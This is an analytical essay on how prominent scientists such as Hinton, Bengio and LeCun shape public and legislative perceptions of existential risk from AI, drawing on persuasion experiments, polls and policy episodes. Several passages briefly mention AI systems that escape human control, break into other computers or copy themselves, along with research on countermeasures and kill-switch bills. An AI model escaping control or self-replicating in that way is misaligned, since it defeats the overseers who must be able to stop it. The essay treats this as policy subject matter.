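In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a framework, the social amplification of risk, to explain why some small accidents cause great alarm while some large dangers cause little. Scientists, journalists, officials and friends pass on information about an event or danger, and each can strengthen or weaken it by choosing what to emphasise. The public's reaction then has further effects, such as lost trust, higher insurance costs or new laws. The Three Mile Island accident caused no known deaths, but it led to stricter regulation and made many Americans more hostile to nuclear power. The framework does not provide a way to determine whether amplification is justified or excessive in a given case.

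Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, applied the framework to Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 to find when people began to associate AI with risk and what kinds of risk they had in mind. People mostly associated AI with existential risk, and this association became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014, although no disaster had prompted it. Neri and Cozman conclude that experts who took public positions were "the real movers of the risk perception of AI". They list new companies and institutes and a White House policy initiative among the secondary effects.

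The best known of these people did not do research in AI. Stephen Hawking was a physicist, and Elon Musk ran a car company and a rocket company. Neri (2020), in *The Risk Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, names both as prominent public figures who warned about AI. In December 2014, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* observed that their recent comments, together with a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had the media "buzzing" about an existential threat. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, accepts that the prestigious commentators of those years were experts in other fields but calls their knowledge of AI "questionable".

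In May 2014, Stuart Russell, Stephen Hawking, the physicist Max Tegmark and a fourth author published an article in The Independent warning that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be the worst mistake in history. Russell was a leading AI researcher, but Hawking was more famous, and a University of Nottingham blog mentions the article under the heading "warnings from Hawking and others". In *What AI researchers say about risks from AI*, Krakovna (2015) complained that the media focused "relentlessly" on Elon Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates, and directed readers to a survey of AI researchers' opinions by the blogger Scott Alexander.

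Hinton and Bengio first raised their alarm in 2023. By then the association between AI and extinction had been popular for more than eight years, so they gave scientific backing to a fear that others had already spread. Galanos's objection does not apply to them because few people know more about neural networks, but that knowledge may not equip them to forecast how AI will affect society.

Neri and Cozman's evidence about causes comes mostly from timing. They say that tracing how the perception spread would require a network analysis, which they leave to a further study. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the spread was due to Hawking and Musk rather than to Bostrom's book or *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about AI released the same year. Twitter users are also not a representative sample of the public.

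Experts have since interpreted accidents in AI too. Hinton amplified the risk, in Kasperson's sense, by comparing the attack on Hugging Face to Chernobyl, while LeCun attenuated it by blaming the test environments.

### One laureate against another

Reporters who cover a dispute usually quote someone from each side, and for AI risk they can find both sides among the scientists who shared a Turing Award. According to a 2023 article reposted by The Living Library, views on the danger "split the field". The article introduced LeCun as joint winner of the award with Hinton and Bengio, then quoted him dismissing the fear.

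Quoting Hinton and LeCun together shows readers that leading scientists disagree about AI risk. A reader who heard from only one of them might suppose that every leading scientist shares Hinton's fear, or that no serious scientist does. Because the two have similar credentials, readers also cannot settle the question by comparing their prizes.

Quoting one scientist from each side can mislead readers about how many researchers hold each view. If 80 out of 100 researchers hold one view and 20 hold the other, quoting one from each group gives the minority half the space with a fifth of the support. This is called false balance. The usual example is climate change, where newspapers kept pairing sceptics with climate scientists long after most of the field had agreed. Pairing would be accurate if researchers were evenly divided. They disagree much more about existential risk from AI than climate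 scientists do about the cause of global warming, so pairing is easier to defend here, but it still doesn't show readers how many researchers agree with each scientist quoted.

Quoting a pair of opposing scientists also leaves out moderate views. A reporter looking for a sharp contrast has little reason to quote a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and wants more study, even if many researchers think that way. People on the same side may have little else in common. After LeCun, the 2023 article quoted Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, and Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the technology industry. Gomez called the discussion "an absurd use of our time", while Whittaker said that there was no more evidence for the danger than in 1950.

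Sometimes the two laureates are answering different questions. LeCun's case against language models does not contradict Hinton's worry about superintelligence, because superintelligence might come from another method, but a reader who sees their remarks side by side may think one of them must be wrong. A reporter could avoid much of this confusion by stating which question each man was answering and including survey results on other researchers' views.

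### Gaps in the evidence for 2026

The Canadian, British and American counts cannot show whether the three laureates dominate today's news. The latest ends in March 2024, before Hinton's Nobel Prize, LeCun's departure from Meta and the Hugging Face attack. The counts also cover AI in general, and reporters may choose different experts when the subject is human extinction. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reports that nearly 60% of articles in an earlier British sample were about new industry initiatives, announcements and products, including running shoes.

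The tone of coverage may also have changed. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen concluded from earlier research that reporters often took the industry's claims at face value, but he noted that most of the studies predated the generative AI boom. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that coverage in leading American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from June 2020 to September 2023 was more critical than researchers had expected from the earlier work. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) also found a cautious tone in three American dailies, though it was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. However, cautious articles can still rely on the same few scientists.

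Newspapers are also no longer the only way to reach a large audience. Jacob Coxon had neither a famous prize nor a nickname, but his post about leaving Anthropic reached a huge number of people. To measure how much the laureates still dominate, researchers would need to collect coverage of existential risk from 2026, including social media, and count repeated versions of the same interview once.

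## What expert warnings do to public opinion

Heavy news coverage of a prominent scientist's warning may not change public opinion. To measure what Hinton's name adds to a warning, researchers could show several thousand people the same text, tell a randomly chosen half that it came from him, and compare how worried the two groups are afterwards. No published experiment appears to have tested Hinton's, Bengio's or LeCun's name this way. The available evidence comes from experiments with other speakers, mostly on vaccines and climate change, and from AI polls and audience votes that did not isolate the speaker's effect.

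### Trust without persuasion

Source credibility is how expert and trustworthy an audience considers a speaker. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested its effect by attributing the same message to different sources, such as a Princeton professor and a high-school class. But real sources also differ in familiarity and perceived political side, so it is hard to know which difference caused an effect.

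Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022), in *When Do Sources Persuade?*, avoided this problem by inventing a news outlet, 24hr Nation. In October 2020 they told some of their 2,497 American participants that it had won an award for independent journalism, others that it had won an "Ignoble Press Award", and a third group nothing. In two later rounds, participants read opinion articles under the outlet's name.

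The invented awards strongly affected trust. People who had heard the outlet criticised trusted it about half a point less on a five-point scale, and roughly half of the effect remained six days later. The effect on persuasion was inconsistent. An article arguing for short-time work, a scheme in which the state tops up wages when employers cut hours, was not measurably more persuasive when readers thought the outlet credible. The effect of an article for trade protection depended on the outlet's reputation. Among people who knew nothing about 24hr Nation, those who read the article ended up 0.18 of a point less favourable to protection than those who read something non-political, whereas among people who had heard the outlet praised, the article's readers ended up 0.38 of a point more favourable. A similar result for gun rights weakened once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

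Hinton's Nobel Prize may likewise have raised people's trust in him much more than their belief in his warnings, although a person's reputation may not affect trust and belief the way a newspaper's does.

### Endorsements during the pandemic

The closest parallel to Hinton in this research is Anthony Fauci, an infectious-disease specialist who became the best-known American scientist of the Covid-19 pandemic. Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*, report ten experiments with 85,191 American respondents. In October 2020, before any vaccine was available, they asked 14,946 people whether they would take a safe and effective one. About two-thirds of those who saw no endorsement said they probably would. Fauci's endorsement raised that figure by 5.5 percentage points, with no clear difference between Republicans and Democrats. Donald Trump's endorsement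 lowered it by 9.2 points, because it put off Democrats far more than it encouraged Republicans.

The researchers repeated the test in spring 2021 with 7,249 people who were still unvaccinated. Endorsements by Joe Biden and Barack Obama now lowered willingness by about ten points, and Fauci's no longer had a measurable benefit. His authority may have declined, partly because Trump had been attacking him. The people who listened to him may also have been vaccinated already, which would have excluded them from the sample.

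Baxter-King and colleagues conclude that information works more reliably than endorsements. When they told some adults in late 2022 about an expected winter wave of infections and the value of a booster, willingness to have one rose by more than eight points among supporters of both parties. This test didn't fully separate information from endorsement, though, because the message began "Doctors and researchers are warning Americans" and cited the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Some of the other information they tested had almost no effect.

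Another of their experiments came closer to testing the effect of authority without argument. In June 2021 they asked people to choose between three mask policies, and for some they labeled one option "Following CDC recommendations." The label raised support for that option by six points. In September, after the CDC had changed its advice, the same label raised support for the newly recommended option by only 1.5 points. People sometimes defer to an expert body without hearing its reasons, but the size of the effect varies a good deal even for the same body.

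*Medical Expert Endorsement Fails to Reduce Vaccine Hesitancy in U.K. Residents* (Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues, 2023) reports that expert endorsement had no effect. The researchers followed 2,247 people through seven surveys between April and June 2021. Half received up to six messages correcting common worries about Covid-19 vaccines, each with a note that most of the doctors and researchers consulted agreed with it. Among people the health service had offered a vaccine by the end of the study, 61.7% of those sent the messages had taken it, compared with 59.6% of those sent none.

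That comparison involved only 812 people, too few to rule out a benefit as large as Fauci's. It also tested the corrections and the endorsement together, so it cannot show whether the experts' support made the corrections more persuasive. A similar experiment in Italy separated the message from its endorsement by comparing experts' support for a message with support from ordinary survey respondents. The experts' support made people more willing to be vaccinated.

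Results from elsewhere are just as mixed:

- **Tanzania.** In a hygiene campaign described in *Experimenting to increase the effectiveness of a national campaign on hygiene behavior*, endorsements by a sports star and a popular model had significant effects. A famous expert on the subject did not.
- **Kazakhstan.** According to *Authority endorsements backfire and social norms fail to increase vaccination intent*, parents became less willing to vaccinate after reading that authorities had endorsed a measles vaccine, even when the authority was the country's chief sanitary doctor. The effect disappeared when the analysis included people without children.
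- **Canada, Japan and the United States.** *Assessing WHO's influence* reports that an endorsement by the World Health Organization made people willing to be vaccinated sooner, but that it added less as other respected bodies joined in.

If the last result also holds for signatures on open letters about AI, Hinton's name at the top of a list would persuade more people than the hundredth professor's, and adding names would soon stop persuading anyone new.

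Scientific prestige may also have little effect on public opinion when scientists endorse a political candidate. The journal Nature endorsed Biden for president in 2020, and *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* found little evidence that the endorsement changed people's minds about which candidate would handle the pandemic or science better.

### What people infer from agreement

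Climate campaigners often say that 97% of climate scientists agree that people are causing climate change. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) tested how such figures affect belief in a nationally representative sample of 2,545 Americans. They asked participants to suppose that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed, and to give their own degree of belief at each level. Among the 847 people who received no other information, each additional point of agreement raised belief by 0.24 of a point on average, so going from 50% to 90% agreement would raise it by roughly ten points.

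Participants also rated how skilled and how biased the scientists were, and both ratings rose with agreement among the scientists. This makes sense, since experts might all agree because they have found the truth or because they share a prejudice. The inference about skill seems to account for part of the effect on belief, though the size of that part differed greatly between samples.

When agreement rose from 97% to 99%, 54% of participants lowered their belief. About half might do so by chance, even if near-unanimity doesn't make people suspicious. On average, such a small step should raise belief by only half a point, and people answering the same question twice on a 100-point scale will often vary by more than that.

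The three laureates have no comparable figure to quote. If 75% of researchers shared Hinton's concern but a debate between him and LeCun led viewers to think researchers were evenly split, the climate result suggests that viewers' own concern would be about six points lower than if they knew the true figure. Views on AI may respond differently, but the calculation gives some idea of how much false balance could matter.

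Orchinik and colleagues also gave some participants a paragraph on the long history and foundations of climate science. It raised their belief in human-caused climate change by 2.4 points beyond the effect of the agreement alone. The paragraph gave readers a reason to think the scientists knew their subject, although it contained no argument that people are changing the climate.

### Scientists as messengers about AI

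Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied the messenger in an experiment on AI. They gave 2,142 Americans either no message or a short text saying that AI would help or harm the environment, and attributed each text to a scientist or a news outlet. Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

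| Message | Attributed to a scientist | Attributed to a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 points | +20.7 points |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 points | −30.4 points |

These changes are relative to people who saw no message. The claims in the text mattered a great deal, almost regardless of who made them. The messenger made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes that Brodeur and colleagues measured, a preference for refrigerators with AI. With so many outcomes tested, chance alone would produce roughly one such result.

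The experiment does not rule out that a scientist as famous as Geoffrey Hinton might sway opinion more than a news outlet. The scientist in the experiment was not famous, and the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions drew on scientific authority. Most people had probably also thought less about AI's electricity use than about whether AI might turn against them, and new facts can strongly influence people without a settled opinion.

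The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of extinction risks, has surveyed people before and after they read or watched real news items. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* found that such items raised awareness among American and Dutch participants. A CNBC article mostly about Stephen Hawking had an unremarkable effect. A CNN video had a larger effect, though it was mostly an interview with James Barrat, a documentary film-maker far less famous than Hawking. In a later study, *AI x-risk in the news*, an item from The Economist raised concern by more than 2.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale, and the study suggests that reputable outlets may be more persuasive.

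The items differed in length, format and argument as well as source, so these results cannot isolate the effect of Hawking's name or The Economist's reputation. Participants who answer the same question before and after reading a frightening article may also guess how the researchers expect their answers to change.

A proper test of how the laureates' names affect opinion would be affordable. If 59% of people agree with a warning about extinction when nobody is named, and Hinton's name adds 5.5 points, as Fauci's did for vaccines, researchers would need about 1,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With roughly 5,000 participants, they could compare four versions: a warning from Hinton, the same warning from an unnamed computer scientist, the warning with no source, and Hinton's warning followed by LeCun's reply.

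### Polls after the warnings of 2023

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, happened to survey Americans in mid-April 2023 and again on 2 and 3 June. In between, Hinton left Google and the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction. Both surveys asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. The share answering "not at all" fell from 27% to 24%, and "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. Rethink Priorities estimates that a randomly chosen person in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen person in April, where 50% would mean no change.

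This comparison comes closest to measuring the effect of that spring's famous warnings, and the change was very small. However, the second survey came only a few days after the statement, so many respondents may not have heard of it. People can also come to believe that AI might destroy humanity without worrying about it day to day.

In June Rethink Priorities also showed the Center for AI Safety's statement to 2,407 people and estimated from their weighted answers that 59% of American adults agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Using the same sentence, a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters in July 2023 found 70% agreement, and a 2024 poll of 273 Harvard undergraduates found about 40%. None of these figures measures the effect of the signatories' fame, which would require a comparison group that saw the sentence without their names.

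People's estimates of the risk are even less stable. In June, respondents were asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15% and the average was 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%. Rethink Priorities' earlier survey had offered a choice of phrases instead of asking for a number, and an estimated 66% of Americans considered extinction from AI "not at all likely". It is unlikely that so many people changed their minds within weeks. More plausibly, most had no firm estimate, in which case a reported doubling of public fear might only reflect a new question.

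Rethink Priorities later asked people who rejected the statement to explain why. According to *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, many said other problems were more urgent or AI was not yet a threat. Only 8.8% said people would keep AI under control. Ordinary sceptics' reasons are therefore much closer to LeCun's view that human-level AI is far off than to his argument about guardrails.

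More people have begun to connect AI with extinction without prompting. The Existential Risk Observatory asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts anyone who names AI, robots or computers. The proportion was 24% in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* and 34% in the later *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. With samples of about 300, each figure could be wrong by five points either way, so the rise was probably real, but its size is uncertain. The observatory guesses that improvements in AI, the "rogue AI summer" and the media attention caused it. If that is right, events raised awareness more than endorsements did, though reporters often asked famous scientists to interpret those events.

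*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) finds "little strong evidence" that prominent warnings have increased public interest in regulating AI. It points out that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the pause letter, the one-sentence statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported that a teenager had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot.

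Search figures are a rough measure of interest because people can read about Hinton's warning in a newspaper and form an opinion without searching. Charts of search trends also usually show each week relative to the busiest one, so a large peak in August 2025 would make earlier interest look smaller than it was.

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children were the most likely to move them to act. Warnings about existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything they have experienced. These explanations are plausible, but the message test did not establish them. The team works for organisations that want the public to demand regulation and was looking for messages that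 would help, so it would have had little reason to play down extinction warnings if they had worked.

In various polls, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, yet AI ranks low when the public lists the most important problems. If these polls are right, the public could believe a famous scientist's warning and it could still have little political effect.

### Two live audiences

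On 22 June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debated LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell before a sold-out hall in Toronto. The resolution was that AI research and development poses an existential threat (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained votes would win. About 67% supported the resolution at the start. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* reports a 3% swing to LeCun's side, and the blog Global Nerdy reports 4%. LeCun and Mitchell therefore won, although most of the audience still disagreed with them.

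A summary published by Munk Debates (2023) says that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but the vote measured only the net swing. If 13% had moved towards LeCun and 10% towards Bengio, the swing would also have been 3%.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Neither speaker was a laureate. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same survey before and after the event.

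| | Toronto, 2023 | Harvard, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Bengio and Tegmark against LeCun and Mitchell | Soares, questioned by Kestin |
| What the audience judged | Whether AI development poses an existential threat | The probability that AI will cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity |
| Before | About 67% in favour | Average estimate of 50.5% |
| After | About 64% in favour | Average estimate of 56.9% |

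The median estimate at Harvard rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. People chose between ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the middle of each range, so any rise in the median had to be at least 20 points. The average rose by about six points. Most people (61%) did not change their answer, while 29 people raised it and six lowered it.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. This fits the usual finding that people are easier to persuade about unfamiliar subjects, though ten people are too few to support a conclusion about experts.

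A speaker without a Turing Award can apparently still make an interested audience more worried. The Harvard and Toronto events differed too much to show whether authority persuades when it is one-sided and cancels out when experts disagree. Soares gave the only talk at Harvard, the two audiences answered different questions, and nearly three years of AI progress separated the events. At Harvard, half of the attendees did not complete both surveys, and those who did may have felt some pressure to agree with Soares, who was also reporting on his own persuasiveness. Neither event had a comparison group or a later survey to check whether opinions lasted beyond the evening.

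Kestin and Soares note that this audience was unusual even before the talk. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% to a similar question. The Harvard version also included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which would tend to raise people's estimates.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Margaret Mitchell complained that Hinton skipped over present harms, and others have extended that complaint to the whole debate. The distraction hypothesis holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in which Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called "fearmongering narratives" unconstructive.

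In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from the harms AI already causes. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, others read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

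The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly raised it. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

On balance, the experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 of a point lower on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests. In the larger third experiment, the difference was small and in the opposite direction.

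Hoes and Gilardi's results are weaker evidence about politics than about individuals. A participant can rate every danger as serious, but a legislature has to choose which bills to debate and a funder has to choose which projects to pay for. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It accepts the results as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to public agendas, funding and regulation. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

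*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the argument that debate about extinction distracts from AI's immediate harms, because attention to those harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside the debate. This is a fair reply to the claim that present harms are now ignored, but it does not show whether they would have received more attention without the extinction debate. If spending on research into biased algorithms rose by 10% in a year but would have risen by 20% without that debate, the debate would have caused some distraction even though spending grew. To test for this, researchers would have to compare how grants, hearings and regulators' time changed in places where the extinction debate was prominent and places where it was not.

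## How lawmakers use eminent scientists

Warnings about extinction seem to move voters only slightly, so a famous scientist may have more effect by speaking to lawmakers directly. Lawmakers invite scientists to testify, quote them in speeches and appoint them to panels. Because much of this is on record, a reader can compare what a politician wanted before hearing a scientist with what the politician did afterwards.

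### Agenda, justification and persuasion

Suppose a senator invites a Nobel laureate to speak about a dangerous chemical. If her colleagues, who had ignored the chemical, start holding hearings on it after his visit, he has helped put it on the agenda. If she had already drafted a ban and quotes him when she introduces it, she is using him to justify an earlier decision. If she opposed a ban until she heard his reasons, he has changed her mind.

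Dates help to tell these uses apart, because a scientist's visit cannot have caused a position that the senator already held. But a senator who changes her position after the visit may be responding to her voters or to an accident reported the same week. One appearance can also serve more than one purpose, since a scientist whom a senator invited to defend her bill may also persuade one of her colleagues.

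Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, used famous guests to set the agenda on AI when he brought Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other company heads to a closed forum on 13 September 2023. More than 60 of the 100 senators came. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who took part, said in MIT Technology Review's *An inside look at Congress's first AI regulation forum* (2023) that she thought Schumer's team had invited the celebrities "to attract the crowd". She accepted that this made sense if the aim was to get senators talking about AI. But she also noticed some senators repeating to the press what the executives had claimed, and recalled Schumer passing on a prediction by Bill Gates that AI would solve hunger.

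Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that individual senators could not ask questions at the morning session, according to ITPro Today's *Tech Titans Including Musk, Zuckerberg Gather on Capitol Hill To Talk AI*. Without being able to ask questions, senators can learn that a subject matters but cannot test what the speakers tell them.

### Bengio before the Senate

Bengio testified under oath before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023, alongside Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Stuart Russell. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists five of the subcommittee's 11 members as present. The chair, Democrat Richard Blumenthal, welcomed Bengio as "one of the godfathers of AI" and said that reciting all his awards would probably take the rest of the afternoon.

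Before any witness spoke, Blumenthal announced, "I've come to the conclusion that we need some kind of regulatory agency." He also said that he and his colleagues were building agreement on standards that included licences for high-risk AI development and independent testing. When Bengio then asked for licences and independent audits, he was supporting a plan that Blumenthal already had.

The transcript also contains a hint that Bengio influenced Blumenthal. Blumenthal had read the witnesses' written statements before the hearing, and he wanted the new agency to invest in research on countermeasures against AI systems that escape human control. Such research was one of Bengio's three recommendations, so Blumenthal may have taken the idea from him. Blumenthal had been warier of agencies in May, when he warned that companies would easily outmaneuver a new one that lacked money and scientific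 expertise. But Sam Altman of OpenAI had proposed an agency at that same hearing, so Bengio was at most one of several people who persuaded Blumenthal to support one.

There is less evidence that Bengio influenced Josh Hawley, the senior Republican present. Hawley opened by listing his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security, and said that the "true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI. He began his questions with Google's stake in Anthropic.

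The senators also asked Bengio about matters far from his research. Blumenthal's first question was about threats to the 2024 election. Bengio suggested that social media companies should give accounts only to people who had proved their identity, and that governments should stop companies from releasing more large pretrained models. The second suggestion would have ended the open release of powerful models, which LeCun has defended for years. Russell said he supported the other witnesses' remarks, and nobody on the panel was known for taking LeCun's side. LeCun made the case for open models to a different committee, the Senate Intelligence Committee, two months later in September, so neither laureate had to answer the other.

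In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law that would create an independent oversight body and a licensing system, but Congress did not enact it.

### The extinction statement in a European speech

On the day of Schumer's forum, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction almost in full during her annual address to the European Parliament. She presented it as a warning from leading AI developers and academics. Bareis and colleagues cite the speech as evidence that talk of catastrophic AI is "materializing in policy decisions".

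Von der Leyen was defending a decision much older than the statement. The Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, which sorts uses of AI by risk and places the heaviest duties on uses such as hiring and policing. On 11 May 2023, almost three weeks before the Center for AI Safety published the statement, committees of the European Parliament had voted to add rules for large general-purpose models. Von der Leyen used the scientists' words to urge lawmakers to finish a bill whose main features were already before them.

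She was the first Commission president to tell the Parliament that AI might cause human extinction, and she proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The statement suited this agenda-setting because it named a danger without recommending a law. A politician could quote it in support of the AI Act, a research budget or a new panel, and no signatory could complain of being misrepresented.

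Bengio later gained more direct influence in Brussels. In the autumn of 2024 the Commission appointed him to chair one of the working groups that wrote its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which tells companies how they can comply with the Act. A chair helps choose the wording of a rule, and companies and campaigners can compare his drafts with the published text. This makes his influence much easier to trace than that of a scientist whom a politician merely quotes.

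### Laureates on both sides of a California bill

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener to regulate the most powerful AI models, those that took over $100 million and more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

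Bareis and colleagues say that the Center for AI Safety helped draft the bill, and they call the bill's framing "distinctly alarmist". Yet the harms it listed fell far short of extinction, and someone who agrees with LeCun about superintelligence could still worry about a $500 million cyberattack.

Famous scientists took opposite sides on whether it should become law:

| Person | Position | Main reason |
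|---|---|---|
| Hinton and Bengio | For | The bill was the "bare minimum" for effective regulation, with no licences and no need for official permission to release a model |
| Yann LeCun | Against | Governments should regulate uses of AI, not research and basic technology |
| Fei-Fei Li | Against | Developers would answer for other people's misuse, and the shutdown rule would discourage the open models that universities rely on |
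| Governor Gavin Newsom | Vetoed it | A rule based on size and cost would miss smaller models that could be equally dangerous, and it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting |

The scientists' letters and articles mostly came too late to set the agenda. The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, and Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig did not send their joint letter until August. By then politicians on each side could cite a scientist. Wiener's office publicised the support of the two "godfathers". Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, called the bill well-intentioned but ill-informed, and cited Li as one of the world's leading thinkers on AI.

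Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, which is closer to Hinton's view than to LeCun's. His stated objection, that the bill ignored smaller models, would if anything support a wider law. But less than two weeks before the veto, he had said publicly that he worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers, which was one of Li's arguments. The veto message does not show whether he found her persuasive or wanted to protect an important industry in his state and welcomed an expert who agreed with him.

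Because eminent scientists disagreed about the bill, Newsom could sign or veto it and still have a famous scientist on his side. If they had all agreed, ignoring them would have hurt him politically.

On the day of the veto, Newsom named Li as one of the experts who would help the state write better rules. She and two colleagues led a group whose June 2025 report recommended more transparency, a system for reporting incidents and protection for whistle-blowers. That September, Newsom signed a new safety bill by Wiener, the one Anthropic supported, which contains versions of all three. Of the four scientists, Li has the best claim to have shaped California's law, though mainly through months of committee work. Her opposition to SB 1047 had probably helped her get that job.

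### Hinton's hour at the Capitol

Hinton spoke to members of Congress behind closed doors on 16 September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had invited every senator by letter, promising "some of the leading experts in the world" (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). The other speakers were Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). No scientist who shares LeCun's view was on the list either.

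AI was already on lawmakers' agenda before Hinton's briefing. Sanders wrote in his letter that the subject had been getting "enormous attention" and pointed to Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic. Six days before the briefing, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Hinton added a deadline. When someone asked him how much time lawmakers had left, he put it at about a year and "not much more", NDTV Profit reported, citing NBC News.

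Sanders billed the briefing as bipartisan, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator who came, according to NBC News, as cited in *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (Fourlis, 2026). Republicans controlled both chambers at the time and decided which bills came to a vote, so Hinton was speaking mostly to people who could not pass a law without the Republicans who had stayed away.

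He had not converted Kennedy either, because Kennedy already had his own bill. On the day of the briefing, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a "kill switch". He sought unanimous consent, a shortcut any senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software for prescribing drugs. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy refused, arguing that another study could delay action further. *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026) called the episode the latest instance of Congress "trying and failing" to advance AI legislation.

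Russell had already proposed a kill switch for AI systems that break into other computers or copy themselves when he testified with Bengio before a Senate subcommittee in 2023. Kennedy belonged to that subcommittee, but the transcript does not list him as present. If Russell's suggestion reached him three years later, it did so indirectly.

Sanders had also made up his mind before the briefing on 16 September, so the briefing did not produce his bill to ban superintelligence. The day before, he told a conference in Washington that he would introduce the bill, as WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports. Tegmark's institute had organised the conference. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, unveiled the bill on 23 September, and it would also create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders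 unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

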